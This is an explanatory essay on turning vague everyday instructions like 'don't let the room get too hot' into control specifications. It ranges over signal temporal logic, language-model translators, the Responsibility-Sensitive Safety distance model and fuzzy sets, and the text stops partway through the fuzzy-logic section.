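# Turning vague instructions into numerical specifications for controlling physical systems

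## What a vague instruction leaves open

A control specification states, in numbers and measured quantities, what a controlled system must do or optimise. Thermostats, lifts, insulin pumps and driverless cars all run on such specifications. The people who use these machines mostly express what they want in everyday phrases, such as "keep a safe distance", "respond quickly" or "don't let the room get too hot". A person, or more recently a program, has to translate those phrases into numbers. Engineers, logicians and machine-learning researchers have proposed quite different ways of doing this, and they disagree about how much of the original meaning the translation preserves.

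To carry out the instruction about the room, a controller switches an air conditioner on and off according to a thermometer. A controller is a device or program that reads signals and operates equipment in response. A signal is a measured quantity that changes over time, here the air temperature. The setpoint is the value at which the controller tries to hold the signal, say 25 °C, and a threshold is the number at which a condition on a signal changes from met to not met.

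Engineers can treat a condition as a hard constraint or as an objective. A hard constraint rules out any plan that violates it. If the limit is 26 °C, a plan that takes the room to 26.1 °C is unacceptable, however cheap it is. An objective is a quantity that the controller maximises or minimises as far as it can. It allows trade-offs, such as accepting an extra half a degree of warmth in exchange for a silent night.

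### The gaps in the sentence

"Don't let the room get too hot" settles none of the following:

- Which signal, from which sensor. The air at the wall thermostat, at the pillow and beside a sunny window can differ by a few degrees, and humidity changes how the same air feels.
- The threshold.
- How long an excursion may last. An open oven warms a kitchen for some minutes and most people don't mind.
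- What counts as a breach. It could be a single reading above the threshold, an hourly average above it, or too many minutes above it in a day. Two six-minute excursions with a one-minute dip between them are either two short events or one long one.
- Exceptions, such as an empty flat, a balcony door that someone has propped open, or a faulty sensor.
- Priority. Cooling costs money and makes noise. A parent who would pay almost anything to cool a nursery at noon may still prefer a warm bedroom to a loud compressor at three in the morning.

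Temperature alarms in commercial buildings already specify part of what "too hot" leaves open. ASHRAE, the American engineering society for heating and cooling, publishes standard control sequences in its Guideline 36, and the documentation on OpenModelica, an open-source simulation tool, describes a software block that implements the guideline's temperature alarms. The block raises an alarm when a zone is 2 °C above its cooling setpoint for 10 minutes, and a more serious alarm when it is 3 °C above for 10 minutes. To define "too hot" this way, somebody had to choose an offset, a duration and a grade of severity. In Johnson Controls' *Space temperature alarming* (2024), a manual page for a commercial controller, the offset and the time delay are also separate settings. A zero in either one disables the alarm, so an installer who enters a delay of 0 because they want no tolerance gets no alarm.

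These rules also specify only when to alert someone, not how hard to run the cooling or how much expense and noise to accept.

### Vagueness, ambiguity and underspecification

The gaps differ in kind, and the kind decides what would close them.

A word is vague when no sharp boundary separates what it applies to from what it doesn't. "Hot" is vague. A living room is not hot at 18 °C and is hot at 40 °C, but temperatures around 26 °C are borderline, and a better thermometer would not settle whether the room is hot.

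Words are ambiguous when they have two or more distinct readings. Ambiguity and vagueness can occur separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) gives "bat" as an example of a word that is ambiguous but not vague, and "bald" as one that looks vague but is not ambiguous. In control requirements, ambiguity often comes from the grammar. "The temperature must not exceed 26 °C for ten minutes" can mean that no excursion above 26 °C may last ten minutes, which would allow nine minutes at 30 °C. It can also mean that the temperature must not exceed 26 °C at any point in the next ten minutes.

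An instruction is underspecified when it lacks information that a specification needs. "If the room passes 26 °C, cool it back to 25 °C" has precise numbers and only one reading, but it sets no deadline, so a controller that takes nine hours to cool the room complies.

One sentence can have several of these defects. Fang, Jin and colleagues (2026) work through an example in their paper on *ClarifySTL*, a system that questions users about their requirements before formalising them. The requirement is that, between seconds 10 and 150, if signal x₁ exceeds 0.2, then signal x₂ will decrease for the next 30 seconds. It omits how far x₂ must fall and is ambiguous about when the 30 seconds begin. They could start when x₁ first exceeds 0.2, or they could occur anywhere between seconds 10 and 150.

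Fields differ in how they use the word "vagueness". Fang and colleagues apply it to missing times, numbers and conditions, which most philosophers would call underspecification. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness* classes the vagueness of words as a form of ambiguity, because one vague expression corresponds to many that are more precise. But the handbook chapter *Ambiguity and vagueness* says that the two have different causes and call for different analytical tools.

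Distinguishing ambiguity, missing detail and vagueness is useful for control because each is fixed differently. A user can resolve an ambiguity by picking a reading, and usually knows which one they meant. A user can often supply a missing detail too, such as a deadline, perhaps after some thought. Sometimes the setting supplies it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a customer who orders filet mignon and will object to a raw one in a restaurant but not at the butcher's, though the order is the same. Vagueness is harder to fix, because whoever replaces "hot" with 26.0 °C draws a line that the word did not visibly have, and 25.9 or 26.1 would have done as well.

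### A tenth of a degree at a time

The classic demonstration of this is the sorites paradox, from the Greek word for a heap. Eubulides, a philosopher of the fourth century BC, usually gets the credit for it. One grain of wheat does not make a heap, and adding a single grain never seems to turn a non-heap into a heap, so a million grains do not make a heap either. With temperatures it goes like this:

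1. A room at 20.0 °C is not hot.
2. If a room at 20.0 °C is not hot, then neither is a room at 20.1 °C.
3. If a room at 20.1 °C is not hot, then neither is a room at 20.2 °C.
4. After 200 such steps: a room at 40.0 °C is not hot.

The conclusion is absurd, and the argument also works in the other direction, from the premise that 40.0 °C is hot to the conclusion that 20.0 °C is hot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) gives three conditions for such a paradox. The cases must form an ordered series on the dimension that decides whether the word applies, neighbouring cases must differ only slightly, and the word must clearly apply at one end and clearly fail to apply at the other. Temperature meets all three. The argument depends on a property philosophers call tolerance, meaning that if a vague word applies to one case, it seems to apply equally to a case that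 is barely different.

Battistel, Vilardi and colleagues (2023), in *An investigation on humans’ sensitivity to environmental temperature*, had 26 people walk between climate chambers held near 24 °C and report whether each new chamber was warmer or colder than the last. Over 3,120 judgments, people were right 75% of the time when the chambers differed by 0.38 °C and 95% of the time when they differed by 0.92 °C. The 0.1 °C step between neighbouring rooms in the series is about a quarter of the smaller difference, so someone who calls one room hot and the next not hot is drawing a distinction they could not reliably feel.

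Slow change is harder still to notice. The review *Thermal illusions for thermal displays* reports that when skin is at a neutral temperature, a rise of 5–6 °C can go unnoticed at half a degree a minute. That figure comes from experiments on stimulated skin, so it does not apply to the air in a bedroom. But people in a slowly warming office can similarly fail to notice the change until a colleague walks in and opens a window.

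In one version of the paradox, 20.0 °C is not hot and 40.0 °C is, so somewhere in the series a temperature that is not hot must come right before one that is. Speakers seem both forced to draw a line and unable to draw it. A specification with a threshold of 26.0 °C draws one, so 26.0 °C passes and 26.1 °C fails. Philosophers dispute whether "hot" already had a hidden boundary, and some engineers prefer to treat hotness as a matter of degree instead of drawing any line.

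### Hot for what?

"Hotter" is precise because it only compares two temperatures, so the vagueness of "hot" does not come from temperature itself. Kennedy makes the same observation about "tall" and "taller" in *The Sorites Paradox in Linguistics*. A speaker can pick out "the tall one" when two people are 1.75 m and 1.5 m tall, but only "the taller one" when they are 1.75 m and 1.745 m tall. Likewise, a speaker can pick out "the hot room" when two rooms are at 20 °C and 30 °C, but only "the hotter room" when they are at 26.0 °C and 26.1 °C.

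The bare adjective needs something to fix its boundary. In one family of theories that Kennedy reviews, this is a comparison class, the set of things the speaker is measuring against. A temperature that is hot for a bedroom is chilly for a sauna. The listener's recent experience also matters. Battistel and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people who came from 30 °C liked a 20 °C room, while people who started at 20 °C preferred 30 °C to 20 °C. A single number for "hot" would be wrong for one of those groups.

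The instruction, however, contains "too hot", and "too" changes what has to be decided. *When just enough is too much* (Erlewine, 2024) sets out and then criticises the classic account, on which something is too hot for a purpose when its actual temperature exceeds the highest temperature compatible with that purpose. In Erlewine's example, a town lets people drive from age 18 to 70, so Fred is too old to drive exactly when he is over 70. The licensing rule sets the boundary, so nobody has to decide whether 71 is "old".

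The link to purposes seems to be general. *The construction of excess and sufficiency from a crosslinguistic perspective* (2013) examines 59 languages and concludes that "too" and "enough" are inherently tied to goals. In *Enough, too, and causal dependence*, Zhang collects counterexamples of a sort from American newspapers and journals. These sentences use "too" without stating a purpose, as in a complaint that property taxes are too high compared with those of neighbouring states. Zhang defines "too" more broadly, as exceeding the upper bound of some interval, which would cover a person who finds the room too hot compared with the room next door. On either account, the listener must find an upper bound that "don't let the room get too hot" does not state.

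Erlewine raises a different objection, using the sentence "The sun is too hot to touch". The sentence is true, but there is no highest temperature at which people can touch the sun, because a cooler sun would still be out of reach. Erlewine therefore defines "too" by causes, so the sentence means that the heat alone is enough to prevent touching, whatever else also prevents it. The two accounts agree in most cases, but they differ for a bedroom next to a building site where drilling keeps the occupant awake at every temperature. An engineer who looks for the highest temperature at which the occupant still sleeps will find none. On the causal account, the room can still be too hot to sleep in, and the relevant number is the temperature at which heat alone would keep a person awake.

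This is a practical reason to ask "too hot for what?" before "how hot?". If the purpose is to store a medicine whose label sets a limit of 25 °C, the label supplies the threshold and the sorites problem doesn't arise. But when the purpose is a good night's sleep, the threshold is still vague because "good" is vague. Most household instructions are probably of this second kind.

### Intent, words and formula

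A specification that closes every gap can still be wrong in more than one way. Ye and Yin (2026), in *Feedback Makes Perfect*, distinguish the intent a person holds, the words the person writes, and the specification, written as a formula, that a translator (a program, now usually a language model) produces from those words. They consider a formula correct when the behaviour it describes matches the intent, so a formula that matches the words can still be wrong.

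An instruction's wording may not capture what the user intends. Suppose a parent asks for a room to be kept from getting too hot because a baby is asleep in it. If the cot is in the sun and the sensor is in the shade, a controller that keeps the sensor below 26 °C may leave the baby at 29 °C. Ye and Yin think such gaps are routine because people omit thresholds and leave triggering conditions implicit, though they would correct these omissions at once if they saw the consequences. Ye and Yin conclude that a better translator alone cannot solve the problem, because it cannot recover information that nobody wrote down. It can fill the gap with a guess, possibly a good one, but the user did not supply that assumption.

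A formula can also misstate an instruction that leaves nothing open. In one of Ye and Yin's trials, the requirement was that a projector blind remain closed for the next five minutes, but a small language model produced a formula that only required the blind to be closed for an instant.

A less obvious slip appears in the worked example from Fang and colleagues. After the user has answered the system's questions, the requirement reads that x₂ will decrease 0.5 for the 30 seconds starting from the first time x₁ exceeds 0.2. The printed result is in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for conditions on signals over stretches of time:

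F[10,150](x₁ > 0.2) → G[0,30](x₂ < 0.5)

Here F means "at some time in the interval" and G means "at every time in the interval". By the paper's definitions, if x₁ exceeds 0.2 at some time between seconds 10 and 150, x₂ must stay below 0.5 from second 0 to second 30. This formula is wrong, even though the conversation removed the ambiguity from the wording. It requires x₂ to stay below 0.5 instead of to fall by 0.5, and it counts the 30 seconds from the start of the record instead of from when x₁ crosses 0.2.

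### Two afternoons

For example, someone tells a controller not to let the room get too hot, then goes out. The room stays at 25 °C except for one temperature excursion on each of two afternoons.

| | Peak temperature | Time at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Afternoon A | 27.0 °C | 8 minutes |
| Afternoon B | 26.2 °C | 15 minutes |

For simplicity, assume that in each excursion the temperature jumps to its peak, stays there for the stated time and drops back to 25 °C. On which afternoon did the temperature violate the instruction?

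A was hotter and B lasted longer, and the sentence gives no way to rank peak temperature against duration. "Both" and "neither" are also reasonable answers. The peaks differ by 0.8 °C, which falls between the two figures from Battistel and colleagues, so a person who walked straight from one room into the other would probably notice the difference. The alarm rule in the OpenModelica documentation gives a definite answer, but it depends on the setpoint. With the setpoint at 25 °C, neither afternoon raises an alarm, because A is too short and B too mild. With the setpoint at 24 °C and the same air temperatures, B raises an alarm and A does not.

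There are five main views about what to do with such an instruction:

- It should become a logical formula with thresholds and time limits, which any record of the room's temperature either meets or breaks.
- The boundary should stay gradual, so that 26.2 °C counts as hot to some degree between 0 and 1.
- It should become a reward function, a formula that scores behaviour and that the controller then maximises, with heat, cost and noise all in one sum.
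- The person should supply the missing numbers, by answering questions, correcting drafts or choosing between examples.
- Nobody can write everyday goals down in full, so any specification is a stand-in that people must be able to overrule and revise.

Much of the disagreement is about three questions of fact. Do people have a definite number in mind when they say "too hot", or do they make one up when someone asks? When they have not given a number, can a language model supply the one they would have accepted? And if the specification is slightly wrong, will a controller that optimises it still keep the room close to what people wanted, or could the room end up far from it?

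## The view that the instruction should become a logical formula with thresholds

Formal methods is the branch of computer science that uses mathematics to prove properties of machines and programs. People who work in it would replace "don't let the room get too hot" with a formula, written in a language that gives every symbol a fixed definition. Any person or computer that correctly checks the same temperature record against the formula gets the same result.

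Engineers can use such a formula to check a model of the design, test it systematically, and monitor the finished product while it runs, as He, Bartocci and colleagues (2021) mention in *DeepSTL*, a paper on turning English requirements into formulas. Engineers can also derive the controller from the formula. Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, describe methods that take a model of the system and a formula for the task, and compute a controller that carries out the task by construction. They add that somebody has to state the task in a formal language, and most users lack the expertise.

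Advocates also like that a formula exposes assumptions. An English instruction can leave out a time limit without seeming incomplete, but a formula has slots for both the threshold and the time limit, so an engineer who never settled on a time limit finds that slot empty.

### Signal temporal logic, piece by piece

Signal Temporal Logic (STL) is a common language for writing formulas about temperatures, speeds and voltages. *Diagnosis and Repair for Synthesis from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2016) describes it as an extension of an older logic to real-valued signals in continuous time.

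The smallest formula is a predicate, which compares a signal with a number. If x is the room temperature in °C, then x ≤ 26 is true at every moment when the room is at or below 26 °C and false at every other moment. "Not", "and", "or" and "if … then" (the arrow →) combine predicates in the ordinary way. Three further operators bring in time. At a moment t:

- G[a,b] φ, "always", is true if φ holds at every moment from t + a to t + b.
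- F[a,b] φ, "eventually", is true if φ holds at some moment from t + a to t + b.
- φ U[a,b] ψ, "until", is true if ψ holds at some moment from t + a to t + b, and φ holds from t up to that moment.

An operator with no interval covers the rest of the record. To require an air conditioner to run its fan on high until the room cools to 25 °C, and to reach that temperature within 20 minutes, an engineer writes (fan = high) U[0,20] (x ≤ 25). Of the three operators, only "until" is strictly necessary, since "eventually φ" is short for "true until φ" and "always φ" means that "not φ" never happens.

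The operators also nest. One of the examples that He and colleagues give is a requirement that whenever the signal V_Mot becomes 0, the signal Spd_Act must, within 100 time units, reach 0 and stay there for at least 20:

G(rise(V_Mot = 0) → F[0,100] G[0,20] (Spd_Act = 0))

Here "rise" marks the moment when a condition becomes true. A monitor may need a long record before it can evaluate a formula like this one. *Diagnosis and Repair* calculates the required length by adding up the upper time limits of the nested operators, which here gives 120 time units after each trigger.

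### Scoring the two afternoons

An engineer could write the instruction about the room in at least two ways. The simpler one is "always at most 26 °C":

G(x ≤ 26)

The other is "whenever the room is above 26 °C, it is back to 26 °C within 10 minutes":

G(x > 26 → F[0,10] (x ≤ 26))

Both afternoons fail the first formula because both went above 26 °C. Afternoon A passes the second because its excursion to 27.0 °C ended after 8 minutes. Afternoon B fails it because every reading in the ten minutes after the temperature jumped to 26.2 °C was above 26 °C.

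The second formula also settles the ambiguity in "The temperature must not exceed 26 °C for ten minutes", because it forbids only periods above 26 °C that last ten minutes. The stricter reading needs a different formula, G[0,10](x ≤ 26), so whoever writes the formula has to pick a reading.

If the limit is 26 °C, a yes-or-no evaluation gives the same result for a room at 26.1 °C and a room at 40 °C. STL can therefore also evaluate a formula as a number, called robustness. For the predicate x ≤ 26, robustness is 26 − x, the number of degrees to spare. "Not" reverses the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger. "Always" takes the smallest value in its interval, and "eventually" takes the largest. *Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specification* (2017) gives a small example in which x must always stay above 3, so the robustness is the minimum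 of x₀ − 3, x₁ − 3 and so on over the interval.

*On the Robustness of Temporal Properties for Stochastic Models* (2013) explains that positive robustness means the formula is true and negative robustness means it is false. The size of the robustness is approximately how far the signal could shift before the verdict changed, according to *Model-based Reinforcement Learning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2020). A robustness of exactly zero does not settle whether the formula is true.

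| | Always at most 26 °C | Back to 26 °C within 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Afternoon A (27.0 °C for 8 minutes) | fails, −1.0 | passes, +1.0 |
| Afternoon B (26.2 °C for 15 minutes) | fails, −0.2 | fails, −0.2 |

Afternoon A scores +1.0 because "eventually" takes the best moment in each ten-minute stretch, and every stretch includes a moment at the room's normal 25 °C, one degree under the limit. The score would be the same if the peak had been 35 °C. Likewise, B would score −0.2 whether its excursion lasted eleven minutes or five hours, because this robustness measures how far the temperature is from the limit, not for how long. An engineer who also cares about the peak has to add a clause, such as "and always at most 28 °C", which means choosing another number.

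Two engineers who agree on the formula can still rank the same afternoons differently if they choose different scores. With the first formula, only the hottest moment counts. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) proposes a score based on averages instead. As a rough illustration, the plain average of 26 − x over an hour that contains the excursion is +0.73 for afternoon A and +0.70 for afternoon B. A was five times worse than B by the hottest moment, but it is slightly better by the plain average. Both averages are positive even though both afternoons broke the limit, so a usable averaged score needs some further device to show correctly whether the limit was broken.

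### Who writes the formula?

Few people who give instructions can write STL, so researchers have tried to automate the translation into it. He and colleagues first collected 130 expert-written STL specifications from scientific papers and industrial documents, with the English requirements behind them, and examined how directly each requirement led to its formula. They classed 46 (35.4%) as clear. Another 43 (33.1%) were indirect, meaning an expert had to add something from the context. One of these requires a vehicle to stay within its lane if its actuators make that possible. The other 41 (31.5%) were ambiguous, and the missing information was in a table or diagram, or was known to someone but not written down. One limits a chip's negative output voltage "to a certain level" and refers the reader to two figures, and He and colleagues give two different formulas for it.

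So about two-thirds of these requirements were not precise enough to determine their formula without help, even though they came from technical documents. Household instructions are unlikely to be more precise.

A collection of 130 examples is far too small to train a translator, so He and colleagues generated their own data. Their program produced random formulas, using the operators about as often as the published specifications did, and turned each formula into English with templates. This gave them 120,000 pairs with a vocabulary of only 265 English words. They then trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, to translate the sentences back into formulas, and reported high quality on the patterns it had trained on. They also noted that the network has to copy numbers and signal names from the sentence into the formula much more often than a translator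 between two human languages does.

Chen, Gandhi and colleagues (2023), in *NL2TL*, used a large language model, GPT-3, to write more natural sentences for random formulas, and human annotators corrected its output. Adding older data gave them about 28,000 pairs of sentences and formulas, with placeholders for the conditions so that a model trained on them learns only the logical structure. In one pair, prop_1 has to come true at some moment between 55 and 273 time units from now. Chen and colleagues trained an existing model, T5, on these pairs and counted an output as correct only if it was entirely correct. Accuracy was 97.5% on sentences written with GPT-3's help and 90.1% on sentences from volunteers. When GPT-3 identified the conditions and the system put them back, the full translation was correct more than 95% of the time for circuits, robot navigation and office email.

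A formula with the right logical structure must still be linked to the actions and objects in the machine's software. *GinSign* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that must find the bookbag and then deliver it to shipping. A translator can produce "eventually prop_1, and after that eventually prop_2", which has the right logic. But the robot's software has no "bookbag" or "shipping", only a backpack and a loading dock, and until someone matches the terms, no program can check the formula against what the robot did. GinSign matches them automatically, choosing from a list of actions and objects that the system's designers have already defined. Its finished formulas were logically equivalent to the reference 95.5% of the time.

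More varied sentences were much harder to translate. In *Enhancing Transformation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic Using LLMs*, Fang, Jin and colleagues (2025) had six experts write 120 sentence-formula pairs by hand, had GPT-4 produce more like them, and had seven annotators spend two months checking the results. The dataset, STL-DivEn, has 16,000 pairs and 4,954 different words. In their translator, KGST, a small language model trained on the pairs drafts a formula, and GPT-4 then revises it using the five most similar known pairs as examples. These examples seem to be important, because GPT-4 scored lower when it revised its own formulas without them than when it did not revise at all.

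*RESTL* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, presented at a 2026 conference) used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many outputs and is trained to favor those that score highly. Four separate models scored each formula on whether it had the right conditions, whether its meaning matched the sentence, whether its length was sensible and how closely it resembled the reference formula.

The paper also gives some typical mistakes of a model without this training. For a signal that "remains" below 0.3, the model wrote "eventually". Another sentence describes a temperature that is above 22 °C for the first two hours and then rises above 30 °C at some time between hours two and four. The model's formula requires the temperature to stay above 30 °C throughout those last two hours. *RESTL* classifies this as redundancy, but the extra clause changes the meaning. A heating controller that followed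 this formula would keep the room above 30 °C for two hours, although the sentence only requires it to exceed 30 °C at some point in that period.

The newest STL translator, *ReasonSTL* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026), handles the arithmetic that real requirements often call for. "Within half an hour", "10,000 ft" and "200 knots" have to become 1,800 seconds, 3,048 metres and 102.89 metres per second before they can go into a formula. The system is a small model that can run on a company's own computers and passes such conversions to ordinary software tools. Ye, Li and colleagues also built a test set, STL-Bench, of 28,880 English and Chinese pairs, 73% of which need at least one calculation.

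| System | DeepSTL sentences | STL-DivEn sentences | STL-Bench, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSTL | 20.0% | 19.9% | |
| GPT-4 | 22.6% | 47.3% | |
| KGST | 45.4% | 55.9% | |
| RESTL | 59.9% | 68.4% | |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.5% | | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 66.0% | | 26% |
| ReasonSTL | 81.4% | | 51% |

The table shows what the papers call formula accuracy, which they don't all measure the same way. The *RESTL* paper describes it as a match of individual symbols with the reference formula. Ye and colleagues give credit only if the whole formula matches, though they allow reordering that doesn't change the meaning. Their 81.4% is for a version of their system without the tools, because the DeepSTL sentences don't need them.

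Automatic scoring can also mark a correct formula wrong because it is written in an unexpected form. When people checked 100 of the English STL-Bench outputs for meaning, Claude Opus 4.7's score rose from 26% to 53%, the same as ReasonSTL's. On about 200 requirements that people had written without templates, the two scored 53% and 54%. Much of the apparent gap between the specialised system and the general one therefore came from notation. A translator that is wrong nearly half the time can only produce drafts, although these models date from spring 2026 and newer ones may well do better.

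In the examples that these papers print, the sentences already contain the numbers. One STL-DivEn sentence concerns a robot that detects an obstacle within 1 metre in the first 60 seconds and must then stay at least 1.5 metres away for 30 seconds, and all of those numbers reappear in the formula. For STL-Bench, Ye and colleagues fixed the thresholds and time limits first, then had a language model write a sentence around them. Chen and colleagues use placeholders that hide the thresholds completely. The scores therefore measure transcription, sometimes with a change of units, and don't show how a translator would handle "too hot" or "as soon as possible". Even the transcription is not reliable. In a sample of 100 formulas from RESTL, wrong values were the most common kind of error, with 18 cases.

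Schön and colleagues built a translator that always produces a well-formed formula. It answers a series of multiple-choice questions about the instruction, such as whether the robot must avoid some place and which one, and a fixed procedure assembles the answers into a formula. The system is small enough to run on a robot's onboard computer. The researchers note that a well-formed formula can still differ in meaning from the intended one. Their formulas use linear temporal logic, which is simpler than STL and has no thresholds or clock times, so "at street 5" is just true or false. The designers have to supply a separate function that determines which positions of the robot count as being at street 5.

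### Traffic law

Traffic law is a natural test for this approach because it already consists of rules, which a driverless car has to obey. Several teams have manually formalised rules for motorways, intersections, overtaking and safe distance. According to *TR2MTL* (Manas, Zwicklbauer and Paschke, 2024), the motorway and intersection work drew on court decisions as well as the written rules, so the statute alone was evidently not enough.

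Manas and colleagues tried to speed this up with language models. They asked several models to translate 50 rules, mostly from German traffic law and the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, into metric temporal logic, another language with "always" and "eventually" over time intervals. GPT-4 got 72.9% right when its prompt included two examples with step-by-step reasoning, and 43.8% when the examples showed only the answers. The most common errors involved logical connectives. For instance, a rule that applies "at roundabouts and crossroads" needs an "or" in the formula, since no car is at both, and only the GPT models used one.

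German law allows drivers to go only as fast as they can while keeping the vehicle under constant control. "Under control" has no definition that a program could use, so before the translation, Manas and colleagues replaced such phrases by hand with more concrete ones, such as a speed below the maximum speed limit. A program can check this, but it is a different rule. A driver who does 90 km/h on an icy road with a limit of 100 follows the new rule but breaks the original.

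A formula can also remain vague if its predicates are undefined. Another rule in the dataset forbids a car from going so fast that it can no longer react to traffic regulations. In the formula this becomes "always keep_braking_speed_limit(ego)", where "ego" is the car under control. The logic is exact, but the difficult part is writing the code that decides when the predicate is true. Manas and colleagues had to write such functions themselves when they used their formulas to monitor simulated cars. The same problem appears in the STL literature, where He and colleagues found that some publications use a predicate called spike(x) and never define a spike.

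### Keep a safe distance

Manas and colleagues mention "safe distance" as a phrase whose meaning can vary with the driver's preference. Engineers have also given this phrase one of the most complete formal definitions. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, who worked at the self-driving technology company Mobileye, set out a model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. They started from the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take "reasonable care" when their actions could harm others.

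A car in the middle lane of a motorway, surrounded by other cars, cannot guarantee that none of them will hit it, so the model does not require absolute safety. Human drivers cope by making reasonable assumptions about how badly others might behave, and the model includes such assumptions explicitly. When one car is following another, the worst case is that the front car suddenly brakes as hard as the assumptions allow. The driver behind takes some time to react, and may even be accelerating during that time. The rear car then brakes, at some minimum rate or harder, until it stops. A distance is safe if the cars don't collide in this scenario.

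The minimum safe distance follows from school physics. A car that brakes from speed v at a constant rate b travels v²/2b before it stops. Let v_r and v_f be the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ the reaction time, a the greatest acceleration of the rear car during that time, b the least braking of the rear car and B the greatest braking of the front car. Then:

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B

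If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before its driver reacts. The third is the rear car's braking distance from the speed it has reached by then, and the last is the front car's braking distance, which reduces the minimum distance.

Suppose both cars drive at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a reaction time of 1 s, an acceleration of 3 m/s² and a front car that brakes at 8 m/s² at most. Two assumptions about the rear car's brakes give these results:

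| | Rear car brakes at 4 m/s² | Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Distance before reacting | 21.5 m | 21.5 m |
| Braking distance from 23 m/s | 66.1 m | 44.1 m |
| Front car's braking distance | 25.0 m | 25.0 m |
| Minimum safe distance | 62.6 m | 40.6 m |

Raising the assumed braking deceleration alone from 4 to 6 m/s² cuts the required gap from about 63 m to about 41 m. If a designer assumes 6 m/s² and the road is so wet that the car manages only 4, a 41 m gap is 22 m too short in the worst case.

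The model allows the gap to be unsafe at times, because no car can keep a safe gap at every moment when other drivers can cut in. If the gap becomes too short, the rear car has the reaction time to respond, and after that it must brake at the minimum rate or harder until the gap is safe again. The rule has a trigger and a deadline, like "whenever above 26 °C, back to 26 °C within 10 minutes". Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car which follows it will never hit the car in front, provided that the front car never brakes harder than B and never reverses. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) states the model in a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof, and proves that there are no collisions in the direction of travel. The guarantee also holds for computer code that the method derives from the model.

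### Has the dispute only moved?

A sceptic can fairly object that the formula has moved the disagreement from which distance is safe to how hard cars brake and how fast drivers react. One of those values alone changes the safe distance by 22 metres. The proof does not settle which values are right, because it takes them as given.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that a larger B covers more of what the car in front might do but makes the rear car drive more timidly. If B is infinite, the rear car has to treat every car ahead as if it were standing still. In the example, this removes the 25 m in the rear car's favour, so the required gaps grow to about 88 m and 66 m. They judge that traffic could not flow normally under such a rule. They want regulators to set the parameters, with different values for wet or icy roads if necessary. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) goes further and calls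 the model's line between assertive and aggressive driving "fundamentally *social*", since it depends on what a particular society accepts.

Supporters of the formal approach reply that it is better to disagree about a visible number. If one manufacturer assumes 4 m/s² and another assumes 6, a regulator can see the difference, ask both for evidence and require a change. Nobody can do this when two drivers merely have different feelings about what is safe. The proof works for any reasonable values, so revising a number doesn't mean starting again.

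This seems right for some of the parameters and only half right for others. Engineers can measure on a test track how hard a particular car can brake on a wet road. But B is the hardest braking the formula assumes from the car in front. That car may be able to brake harder, so any value of B accepts some risk in exchange for shorter gaps, and no measurement can decide how much risk is acceptable. Still, the formula separates the factual part of "safe" from the part that is a choice, which the original phrase did not do.

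The room is a less favourable case. Both the 26 °C and the 10 minutes are more like B than like the brakes. An engineer can change 26.0 to 26.5 in a few seconds, and every proof and monitor will work as well as before, but no test track would show which of the two is "too hot".

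## The view that the boundary should stay gradual

People who prefer gradual boundaries object to any sharp limit, whether it is set at 26.0 °C or 26.5 °C. They think "too hot" has no sharp edge, so a specification with one misstates what the speaker said.

A sharp boundary can also make a machine work poorly. Suppose an air conditioner runs at full power above 26.0 °C and switches off at 26.0 °C or below. If the temperature hovers around that point, the compressor keeps starting and stopping in response to changes that the people in the room don't notice. Many thermostats use two thresholds instead, for example starting to cool at 26.5 °C and stopping at 25.5 °C. This prevents the rapid switching without any theory of vagueness. But the air conditioner is still either off or at full power, so it runs as hard at 26.6 °C as at 35 °C.

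### Grades of membership

Lotfi Zadeh, an electrical engineer at Berkeley, introduced the mathematics of gradual boundaries in *Fuzzy Sets* (1965). An ordinary set either contains an object or doesn't, but an object can belong partly to a fuzzy set, with a grade between 0 and 1. Each fuzzy set has a membership function, a curve that gives the grade of every possible value.

An engineer might represent "too hot" with a curve that stays at 0 up to 24 °C, then rises in a straight line to reach 1 at 30 °C. Between those temperatures, a room at x °C is too hot to the degree (x − 24) / 6.

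| Temperature | Degree of "too hot" |
|---|---|
| 24.0 °C | 0 |
| 26.0 °C | 0.33 |
| 26.1 °C | 0.35 |
| 26.2 °C (peak of afternoon B) | 0.37 |
| 27.0 °C (peak of afternoon A) | 0.50 |
| 30.0 °C | 1 |

Going from 26.0 to 26.1 °C, which turned a pass into a failure under the formula, now changes the degree by less than 0.02. On afternoon A the thermometer read 27.0 °C, and the degree of 0.50 means that this temperature is a halfway case of "too hot". These degrees are not probabilities, and nobody was unsure of the temperature that afternoon.

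Degrees also offer an explanation of the sorites paradox. On this view, the premise "if a room at 26.0 °C is not too hot, then neither is a room at 26.1 °C" is very slightly less than true, although it seemed undeniable. The degree of "not too hot" is 1 minus the degree of "too hot", which gives 0.667 at 26.0 °C and 0.650 at 26.1 °C. In Jan Łukasiewicz's many-valued logic, an "if … then" statement falls short of full truth by the drop in degree from its first half to its second. The drop here is 0.017, so the premise is true to degree 0.983. There are 60 such steps between 24 and 30 °C, and their losses add up to 1. Someone who accepts every step makes 60 tiny errors, which would explain why the argument is so persuasive and its conclusion so absurd. This is probably the best reason to think that degrees describe vagueness itself and are more than a convenience for engineers.

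### From words to a cooling level

In *Outline of a New Approach to the Analysis of Complex Systems*, Zadeh (1973) went on to describe whole systems with such words. A linguistic variable takes words as its values, so a temperature can be "cool", "warm" or "hot". Rules connect the variables, as in Zadeh's example "IF x is small THEN y is large".

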